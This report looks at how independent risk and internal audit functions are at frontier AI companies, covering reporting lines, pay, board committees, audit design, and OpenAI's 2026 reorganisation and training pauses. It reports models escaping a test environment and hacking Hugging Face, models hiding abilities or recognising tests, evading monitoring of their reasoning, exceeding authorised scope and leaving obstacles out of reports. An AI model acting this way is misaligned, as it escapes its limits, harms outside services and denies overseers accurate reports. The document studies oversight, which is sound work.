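# Independence of internal risk and audit functions at AI companies: pay, reporting lines and board committees

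## Who checks risk inside an AI company, and what independence means

Companies that develop advanced AI models employ people to judge whether those models are too dangerous to train or release. These people are often paid partly in company shares or options, and they often report to executives responsible for releasing products. A board of directors oversees the company and does much of its work in committees. The committee that hears about model risk may have other duties, or members with ties to management.

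Banks and listed companies have dealt with versions of this conflict for much longer, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. People disagree about what AI companies should do about it. Some would separate the staff who check risk from the teams that build the models. Others would keep the two close together, so that the people who understand a model best also decide what to do about its dangers. A third group has little faith in checks by any employee and would rely on outsiders. The argument depends on who sets the checkers' pay, whom they report to, how the board divides its work and what ties board members have.

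### One release decision

Suppose a company has finished training a language model and its chief executive wants to release it next month. The research and product leads who built the model are the first to deal with its dangers. They know what went into the training, they choose the safeguards, and they own the risk, meaning they have to manage it and answer for the result. If the company has a safety framework (a published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models), they have to apply it.

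Other employees, who make up the risk function, then assess the model and challenge the builders' view of it. The executive who leads them is the chief risk officer. In this example, they test whether the model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, find that it sometimes does, and write that the safeguards are too weak. They can advise and object, but management decides whether to release the model.

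Internal audit tests whether the company's risk management works; it does not assess the model a second time. Auditors check whether the risk staff ran the tests that the framework calls for, whether they ran them on the version that will be released or on an earlier one, and whether anyone softened the conclusion between the draft and the final memo. The head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive, reports the findings to the board.

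Some members of that board may be executives. The rest are non-executive directors, who hold no management job. They work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, as Schuett notes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), so they need an ally inside the company who does not answer to those executives. The board's audit committee oversees financial reporting, the external auditor and usually internal audit. The risk committee oversees how much risk the company takes and how it manages that risk. In the example, the risk staff's warning would normally go to the risk committee and the auditors' findings to the audit committee. Some boards combine the two committees, so the same people would review the warning about cyberattacks and the quarterly accounts.

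### The three lines model

This division of duties follows the three lines model, in which the builders are the first line, the risk function is the second and internal audit is the third. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the main professional body for internal auditors, published the current version in 2020. The IIA (2020) shortened the name from "three lines of defense" on the grounds that decisions about risk involve seizing opportunities as well as defending against losses. Schuett proposes that AI companies adopt the model, but critics say it is bureaucratic and can create a false sense of security.

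The lines are roles and need not match departments. They all operate at the same time, and the IIA allows one team, or even one person, to have both first-line and second-line duties. For example, a safety researcher works in both lines if they train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also write the assessment of whether the refusals hold up.

Internal auditors may not take management decisions or vouch for work that they are, or recently were, responsible for. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), if a chief audit executive temporarily takes on a task outside auditing, an independent third party must provide assurance on that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. For example, an audit chief who helped draft her company's safety framework in the spring could not have her own staff audit it that autumn.

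The model also limits how independent the risk function can be. Its staff support and challenge decisions as managers make them, so in the IIA's view they are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line. A company may still give its chief risk officer a direct line to the board, and the law requires such arrangements at some regulated financial institutions. But the risk team cannot do the auditors' job, however good it is, because the auditors also have to examine the risk team's work.

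### Financial audit and safety audit

The word "audit" is confusing here because most of the law on corporate audit concerns money. A financial audit checks whether a company's accounts are right, while a safety audit checks whether the company assesses and limits the dangers of its models in the way it claims to. A company can carry out a thorough financial audit without ever attempting a safety audit.

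Listed companies in the United States must have their accounts audited, and federal rules govern who oversees the auditor. *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), bars stock exchanges from listing a company, with some exemptions, unless its audit committee meets certain conditions. The committee must appoint, pay and oversee the accounting firm that audits the company, and must settle any dispute between that firm and management over financial reporting. It must also set up a channel through which employees can anonymously raise concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters". The rule doesn't mention AI or product safety. An engineer who thinks a colleague rigged a safety test therefore can't use the channel to report it unless the company has chosen to widen its scope.

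Stock exchanges add their own rules. The New York Stock Exchange's rules, published by the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator), put the integrity of the company's financial statements first in the minimum purpose of an audit committee. The exchange also requires companies to have an internal audit function that assesses risk management and internal control. A company may hire an outside firm for that work, but not the firm that audits its accounts. Newly listed companies have had a year to set up the function, and in August 2026 the SEC gave notice of the exchange's proposal to extend this to five years. Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, had no internal audit requirement when the SEC (2013) compared the two.

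These rules bind only listed companies, so they do not cover privately owned AI developers. Practice also differs somewhat from the rules. Four years ago, in 2022, Schuett found that the big technology companies, all listed on Nasdaq, seemed to have internal audit departments anyway, but that these often neglected the risks of AI to society. Medium-sized research laboratories usually had no internal audit team then.

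Until recently, there was little law to use as a model for safety audits. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) distinguish audits required by statute, such as those of financial statements, from voluntary ones. Japan then had no statutory audit aimed at AI, and a financial auditor there would examine an AI system only if it mattered to the accounts or the controls behind them. In a voluntary audit, the auditor has to plan the objective, scope and timing, and everyone involved needs to understand its purpose in the same way. The audit can cover the AI system or the organisation that runs it. A company's "safety audit" could therefore be a week of outside testing on one model or a full review of whether staff follow the safety framework.

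The existence of an audit committee proves little about safety, because it shows only that some directors oversee the accounts and the accountants. To learn more, an outsider would have to check whether the committee's charter covers model risk, whether the internal audit plan includes the safety framework, and whether anyone on the audit staff can read a technical evaluation well enough to find fault with it.

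### Four powers

Risk and audit chiefs are independent only if someone other than the executives they check can appoint and remove them, set their pay and budgets, and receive their reports unedited. If the head of research holds even one of these powers over the chief risk officer, he can use it to discourage unwelcome findings. For example, testing a large model takes computing power and scarce staff, and refusing to fund either can stop an inquiry before it produces any findings.

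Organisation charts tend to obscure who a risk or audit chief answers to, because the chief often has two superiors. The functional reporting line runs to whoever appoints and removes the chief and sets the chief's pay and work. The administrative line covers day-to-day matters such as expenses. The IIA says a chief audit executive should report functionally to the board and, ideally, administratively to the chief executive. It warns against a chief audit executive reporting administratively to the finance chief while auditing the treasury department, which the finance chief runs. The equivalent in an AI company would be an audit chief who reports to the head of research and audits the evaluation team that the head of research runs.

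The rules for outside accountants and the professional standards for internal auditors do not hand out the four powers in the same way.

| Power | Outside financial auditor, under the US listing rule (eCFR) | Chief audit executive, under the 2024 standards (IIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove | Audit committee | Board authorises both |
| Set pay | Audit committee | Senior management, with "input" from the board |
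| Set budget | Audit committee determines the funding, and the company must provide it | Board approves |
| Receive the report | Audit committee, directly | Board and senior management |

The important difference is that directors set the accounting firm's fee, while the internal auditor's salary and bonus are set by the managers whose work the auditor examines, with the board only consulted. Chief risk officers have even less protection, because the three lines model lets each company and its regulators decide whom they report to.

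A report can reach the board unedited even if managers see its findings first. The IIA expects auditors to discuss disagreements with senior management before reporting to the board, so that the board gets accurate facts and hears management's side. It considers pressure on auditors to suppress or change a finding an impairment of independence. As a safeguard, the board should meet the chief audit executive without managers present at least once a year.

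Independence is freedom from conditions that might bias the checker's work. It is separate from objectivity, which the IIA's glossary defines as "an unbiased mental attitude". An outsider can look for biasing conditions in a charter or an employment contract, but nobody can inspect an attitude. A risk officer who owes her job to the head of product may still judge his model fairly, at some risk to herself. An auditor with all four protections may still go easy on the builders because he admires them. The case for independence is that it makes an honest answer less risky for the person giving it, though it doesn't guarantee honesty.

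If directors hold the four powers, their own ties to the company matter. An independent director is a non-executive director who has no material tie to the company or its managers, as judged by a stated test. These tests vary. The New York Stock Exchange's test, as described in the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, excludes anyone who worked for the company in the past three years. A researcher who left an AI developer last year and joined its board would therefore be non-executive but not independent. Audit committee members must also pass a federal test, which bars them from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company and from being affiliated with it, for instance by controlling its shares. The rule in the eCFR lets a company phase this test in after its first public offering. One committee member must pass at the start, a majority after 90 days and the whole committee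 after a year.

### How independence is lost

A risk or audit function can come to serve the people it is supposed to check, even if it has the right name and the right place on the organization chart. This is called capture, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

Pay can weaken a risk officer's independence when her variable pay (bonuses, equity and anything else that depends on results) rises in value if the launch she is assessing goes ahead. Companies can try to limit this problem by paying awards out over later years (deferral) and cancelling or recovering them if harm or misconduct comes to light (clawback). Reporting lines can also weaken her independence when the executive whose project she is reviewing decides whether she keeps her job. Poor committee design can make even an otherwise independent risk officer ineffective, if the directors who receive her warning have no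 time to read it or are too close to management to act on it.

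## The case for separate, independent risk and audit functions

Advocates of independent risk and audit functions point out that boards depend on executives, who may want a release to go ahead. Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that companies building the most capable models therefore need a team that tests their risk management and reports to the board.

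### Schuett's argument

Managers may not notice that their risk practices are failing. For example, the evaluations a company runs to find out what a model can do may miss a dangerous ability because staff never test for it, or because the model behaves differently in ordinary use than it did in the laboratory. Most evaluations record what a model does but not why, so they would mislead everyone if a model learned to hide an ability during testing.

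Managers who do notice a problem may keep quiet. The people who evaluate a model during training are often the ones building it, and Schuett thinks they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. In 2024, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind committed each company to pause if its safeguards were too weak for a model's abilities. A pause is very expensive, so the staff who judge the safeguards also have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read the documents to check whether a team had applied the framework seriously or only as a formality.

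The board can't easily find this out for itself. Schuett calls this a principal-agent problem, because the board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk but depends on executives (the agents) who know more about it. A chief risk officer only partly solves the problem, because that officer is also an executive. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report.

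Schuett illustrates the gap with OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Board members reportedly felt Altman had withheld important information and lied to them. Several had to resign after staff and the public objected. Schuett admits it is hard to say what internal audit would have changed, so the episode is better evidence of the problem than of his solution. He adds that boards have since taken on more of these decisions. For example, the safety framework OpenAI published soon afterwards lets its board overrule management.

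Finally, internal auditors could give whistleblowers someone to go to. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she says so. An internal auditor does not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditor works for the company, the engineer doesn't have to send sensitive details outside it. Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors don't typically do this.

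### Friction, capture and skill

Schuett concedes that auditors would slow down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, and that fixing them and repeating the tests could have added weeks or months. But he argues that such delays can also protect the company. Alphabet's shares lost 9% of their value, about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

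That answer is incomplete. Google itself bore the losses from Bard's mistakes, and quickly, but the harm from a badly tested model may fall on people outside the company much later. A company that counts only its own losses could reasonably decide that auditors aren't worth the delay. Schuett seems to accept this, since he says society should not rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily and that regulation may eventually have to require it.

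Capture of auditors by management is a more serious problem, and Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. In his earlier paper on the three lines model, he notes that people in other industries often see internal auditors as intervening too late and siding with management. Captured auditors may leave a board believing it has an independent check when it doesn't, whereas a board without internal auditors at least knows it is relying on managers. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors and independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). He would not let them replace internal audit, because outsiders may lack context, companies may refuse to show them sensitive work, and they usually see a company at a single moment. His case for separate internal functions therefore depends partly on outsiders to check them.

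The benefits also depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both AI and internal auditing. Schuett suggests that companies train some AI specialists in auditing and some auditors in AI. Even skilled auditors would lack an agreed standard to audit against, because good practice in AI safety is not yet settled. They could much more easily check whether a team followed its company's rules than whether those rules were good.

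There is little evidence that separate, independent risk and audit functions reduce risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model works. There is more research on internal audit alone. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and the perceived fall in risk may not be real. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. These findings may carry over to checks such as whether staff followed a testing procedure, but they are weaker evidence that auditors would spot a dangerous ability that the evaluators had missed.

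Despite these limits, the argument still supports the claim that boards lack a source of information that managers don't control. It does not show how much safer a company would be with one.

### Advice without ownership

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) places internal audit in a larger structure drawn from industries such as finance and aviation. The structure has six parts: decisions by senior managers, advice and challenge, company culture, board oversight, audit, and public disclosure.

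One proposal is for a named senior manager to own each risk and for a chief risk officer to run the process without making the risk decisions. If the same person ran the process and made the decisions, nobody would be in a position to challenge those decisions. Its proponents argue that without a separate adviser, managers are likely to put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety.

Campos and colleagues also trace the information problem further down the company than Schuett does. Employees at every level have reasons to report good news and withhold bad news, so senior managers may hear only a small part of what matters. A chief executive could then mislead the board even if she tells it everything she knows. For this reason, they want internal auditors to be able to investigate any process in the company and to report to the board's audit committee. They warn that risk processes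 without regular independent checks can become "purely performative", though they offer no data on how often this happens.

In 2024, Schuett found no public sign that leading AI developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. Seven of the 12 companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 0% for internal audit.

### What experts said in 2023

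Experts already favoured these structures in principle. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at AI companies and most of the rest at universities, think tanks and non-profits. Not everyone answered every question. The scores below run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

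| Practice | Answers | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Mean score, AI company staff | Mean score, other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 1.53 | 1.25 |

Respondents agreed with almost every practice on the list, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Agreement averaged 85.2% across the practices and reached 98% for third-party audits of models. About one in ten respondents answered "I don't know" on the risk committee and the chief risk officer. Excluding those answers, agreement rises to about 91% and 88%, respectively.

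Company staff were less favourable than other respondents towards internal audit and more favourable towards the other two practices. Internal audit was the only one of the three that the survey described as independent of senior management. However, the groups were small and none of these differences was statistically significant, so the results don't establish that insiders like oversight less when they can't control it.

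Schuett and colleagues chose the survey's experts themselves and say their selection was probably biased towards people they knew of. They suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they did not ask respondents for their reasons. The results record expert opinion from three years ago and can't show that the practices work.

### How to build an audit team

Schuett left open how a company would set up an internal audit function in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines four choices: what to audit, what auditors may see, how often they audit and who employs them.

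On scope, they point out that AI companies already pay outsiders to test models for dangerous abilities, while hardly anyone tests the organisation around the model. They would have auditors work at three levels:

- **Model:** whether evaluations measure what they claim to and whether safeguards hold up under attack.
- **System:** whether the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), monitors how people use it and responds to incidents.
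- **Governance:** who decides on a release, and whether objections reach them.

An audit at only one level leaves gaps. Good model evaluations don't help if someone steals the weights. Documented policies can also hide poor practice. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but left known security flaws unpatched until attackers used them. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they also cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards.

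Access determines how much auditors can conclude. They can tell from policies and written procedures whether a control looks sound, but they need interviews, incident records and often technical logs to learn whether staff follow it. Model audits may need the most sensitive material, including weights, and a leak could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors examine this material in "clean rooms", locked-down environments that they cannot copy anything out of, and limiting their time and number of queries. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, temporary and limited access to the internal reasoning of two models. If a company refuses access, its auditors should say that they can offer only limited assurance and explain why.

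Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI model releases are roughly 110 days apart. At a company that kept to that pace, a yearly audit would cover about one release in three. Full audits every quarter would take safety staff away from their own work, so they suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals. Yearly audits are enough for governance, which changes slowly. Auditors could review model testing more often after an incident or an unexpected jump in ability, and software could check logs and access controls continuously. When something unexpected happens, auditors could carry out a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

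The last choice is who employs the auditors. A company can hire its own team, outsource the work to a firm, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues call this hybrid "co-sourcing" and rate the risks of each option as follows.

| Risk | In-house | Hybrid | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak independence or credibility | Medium | Low | Low |
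| Missing expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| High or inflexible cost | Medium | Low | Medium |

They favour the hybrid because each side makes up for the other's weaknesses. The internal audit chief knows how the company works, sets the audit plan with the board's approval, and can check whether managers fix what the auditors find. Outside specialists add skills the company's own auditors lack, and their involvement makes it harder to say that the company is judging its own work. The company can restrict the most dangerous material to its own auditors, or even to the chief alone, and can bring in more specialists for a large audit without hiring them permanently.

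The ratings are the researchers' own judgments and aren't entirely consistent about independence, since the researchers say elsewhere in the paper that a hybrid may raise more doubts about independence than full outsourcing. In their main example, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This kind of arrangement protects secrets, but its weakness is that the outsiders must take much of what the insiders tell them on trust. A hybrid therefore still needs a chief audit executive whom managers cannot pressure. It also needs clear rules on who is responsible for each finding, or each side may assume that the other is following it up.

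### An audit of one evaluation

Campos and colleagues recommend rules that pair a measurable sign of danger with a required level of protection. Such rules make an auditor's job easier because they leave less to interpretation. Suppose a company's safety framework requires staff to test every model on a set of hacking tasks before release, giving it ten attempts at each task. If the model solves 60% or more of the tasks, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing it. The evaluators report that a new model solved 54%, and the head of research concludes that it can be released with the existing safeguards.

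The chief audit executive's board-approved audit plan includes a review of cyber evaluations. She limits the review to whether this evaluation followed the framework, and leaves whether 60% is the right threshold for another audit. Her team is two staff auditors and an outside specialist in testing models, none of whom helped write the framework or run the tests.

The auditors first check whether the written procedure would satisfy the framework if staff followed it exactly. It would not, because it doesn't say which version of the model to test.

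Then they compare the digital fingerprints of the file the evaluators tested and the file due for release, and they don't match. The product team had trained the model for two more weeks after the test to improve its coding. The logs show that the evaluators gave the model one attempt at each task instead of ten. One evaluator says in an interview that she asked for more time and her manager refused. An early draft of the evaluation memo recommended testing the final version, but the memo sent to the head of research left this out.

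The auditors record each finding's seriousness, its likely consequence, a recommendation, and the manager responsible for fixing it. The most serious finding is that the 54% score came from a different model, tested with too little effort, so the version due for release could score above 60%. They recommend fully testing that version. The head of research agrees but disputes that two weeks of training could have made much difference, and the report includes his objection.

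The chief audit executive presents the report to the board committee that oversees her work. She tells the directors that the evaluation did not follow the framework and that nobody yet knows which side of the threshold the model is on. She makes no recommendation on whether to release the model. The directors can press the chief executive to wait for the new test, or insist on it if they have the power to overrule him. Her team later checks that the test took place and that someone corrected the procedure.

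This audit might come too late to affect the release. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days of work for an audit of a cyber evaluation, or five weeks for four people. If the chief executive wants to release the model next month, the company has to delay the launch or accept that most of the findings will help only with the next model. But comparing the two fingerprints is much quicker, so the company could do it before every release.

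## The case for keeping risk decisions close to the people who build the models

An audit that takes five weeks may end after the company has released the model. Supporters of integration think such delays are hard to avoid when separate staff do the checking. They want safety staff to work inside the research organisation and the executives who run development to make the risk decisions.

OpenAI moved in this direction in July 2026 when it merged its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was important to integrate safety work with the development of frontier models (the most capable ones). In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*,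 he said safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

### Knowledge and speed

Few people understand a frontier model well. Its behaviour depends on details such as which answers earned rewards in training and which tools it could use, and the people who know these details mostly work on the model. A separate risk team has to ask them, so it learns about problems late and second-hand, often after the builders have settled the design and the product team has planned a launch. A safety researcher on the training team can object earlier, when the design is easier to change. For example, she might notice that a proposed reward would teach the model to hide failed tests, and get her colleagues to fix it the same afternoon.

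Testing methods also change faster than audit plans. Chen wrote in the memo announcing the July merger that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI had already begun to rely more on automated evaluations to keep up with faster releases. An auditor who spends three months checking a testing procedure may report on tests that are no longer in use.

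Some decisions have to happen within minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). The system passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. After the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These teams have to know what the model was supposed to be doing, and they have no time to explain it to an auditor. An auditor could still check afterwards whether they met the deadline.

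But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its own experts made a serious mistake. In July, its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close tabs on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

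Builders know more about a model than auditors do, but they may all share the same wrong assumption. An auditor doesn't need their expertise to ask which training runs nobody is monitoring. The builders' knowledge is therefore a good reason to involve safety staff early, but a weaker reason to leave the final judgement to the builders.

### One accountable decision-maker

Supporters of integration also argue that responsibility is clearer when one person decides. If a risk team, an audit team and a committee all review a release, each may assume that another has caught the serious problems, and the executive who releases the model can later say that everyone approved it. An executive who decides alone can't share the blame, and so has a reason to examine the evidence closely.

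Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that the group's guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions".

Other companies are often less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published frameworks of 12 AI companies and found it unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. A company that wants the benefits of a single decision-maker would at least have to specify who that person is.

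A company can make one executive solely accountable for a risk and still keep independent checks. Campos and colleagues propose such an arrangement, in which a chief risk officer challenges the executive who owns the risk.

### Criticism of the three lines model in banking

Critics of bank regulation have made similar complaints about the three lines model. The best known complaint is in *Changing banking for good* (2013), by the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers that investigated the conduct of British banks after the financial crisis. The Commission criticised the model for promoting a "wholly misplaced sense of security", blurring responsibility and diluting accountability, as Reputability's blog post *Three lines of defence dangerous* (2013) records.

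The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards described many banks' controls as "Potemkin villages", because they gave the appearance of oversight without the reality. Senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". In *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the Bank of England quoted the Commission's warning that responsibility "too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

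Bankers and academics went on debating the model. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, lists "siloed knowledge, disputed accountabilities, excessive duplication and expertise concerns" among the difficulties it has contributed to. Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya had posed the question in the title of a 2018 article in the journal Global Policy, *Three Lines of Defence: A Robust Organising Framework, or Just Lines in the Sand?*

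These complaints could support dropping the model and putting full responsibility on the people who take the risks, but the Commission's findings also support giving the checkers real power. It found that internal auditors "lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively", according to Accountancy Age's *Auditors acted as “cheerleaders” for questionable bank reporting* (2013). Some of the executives who best understood a bank's risks had no access to the board's decision-makers, or too little standing to speak up. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, which has an interest in the matter, welcomed the report and said internal audit must play a central role in reform.

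The Commission wanted regulators to hold named senior bankers responsible for particular duties, with the power to fine or ban them, and wanted reckless misconduct to be punishable by prison. It also wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board. A named non-executive director would protect internal audit's independence, and a bank would need the non-executives' agreement to dismiss or punish its audit chief.

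This is limited evidence for either remedy. An inquiry into banks that failed under weak checkers can't show that strong ones would have prevented the failures. The evidence also gives little support to an AI company that adopts only the single decision-maker, because the Commission wanted regulators to be able to punish that person.

### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

The case for integration also depends on whether the people in charge will stop when they should. OpenAI's leaders say they will. Greg Brockman, its president, called the company's mission "invariant" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* that getting AI safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". If they mean it, OpenAI may need independent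 checkers less, and two decisions in 2026 partly test whether they do.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause lasted two weeks and covered its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused AI development over safety concerns.

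OpenAI based the decision on the Hugging Face attack and on early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking in OpenAI's framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, the decision belonged to leadership, and Altman and Pachocki defended it in public. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who made the decision or what its internal advisers recommended.

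The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the hack, but that expense was separate from the pause. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

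OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It also judged its own safeguards good enough for release, though it planned to limit access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders would accept some delay for safety. It is weaker evidence that they would do so without pressure, because they acted after their models had attacked other companies. The framework already required strong safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so OpenAI was partly keeping an earlier promise. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort but argued that more researchers would have left without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*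 (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns.

Anthropic, traditionally more cautious in public than OpenAI, reached a different conclusion about its own models. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had little way to check. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify inside a company that a model behaves as intended.

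### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the Astra model it had launched that month. The update "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

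This is better evidence for integration than the August pause. The problem was the model's behaviour, which a threshold for dangerous abilities could have missed. OpenAI's own staff tested the model, and its leaders gave up a planned release because of the results, while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. They took about seven weeks to release a replacement.

Still, almost everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI. Outside researchers can't compare GPT-6.1 Astra with other models, because the company never released it. They also can't tell whether OpenAI's leaders had approved earlier models with similar results.

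OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The passage shows that OpenAI was willing to release a model that was worse than GPT-6 in this respect. Whether OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1 is unclear, because the passage doesn't compare the two models.

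GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. In some tests, it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Both results make internal tests harder to trust. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results can mislead even the people who work closely with it.

OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and cut off their internet access before resuming, according to Bloomberg. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the GPT-6.2 release, says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also says that the company's internal advisory group and a board committee "may" review and oversee its decisions, but doesn't make clear when they must.

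Several people who might have argued for another pause have also left. Besides Heidecke, they include the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who led safety teams. OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, the third safety group it has dismantled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Jan Leike, who led one of the earlier groups before leaving in 2024, accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Supporters of integration could reply that moving safety staff into research gives them more influence. To judge who is right, outsiders would need to know how often those staff object to a release and what happens when they do.

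### Weaker commitments to pause

The industry's written promises to pause were getting weaker even as OpenAI paused some of its work. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic justified the change by what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others did not. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

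Anthropic has a point that if the most careful company stops and its rivals carry on, less careful developers may end up building the most powerful models. But the new policy removes the promise when competition is closest, which is when executives have the strongest reason to play down a risk.

OpenAI made a related change in 2025, saying it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*. These conditions are stricter than matching a rival's safeguards, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

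The trend may be wider. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. They accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The panel included several researchers who were already very worried about advanced AI, so its criticism of the companies' motives is not neutral.

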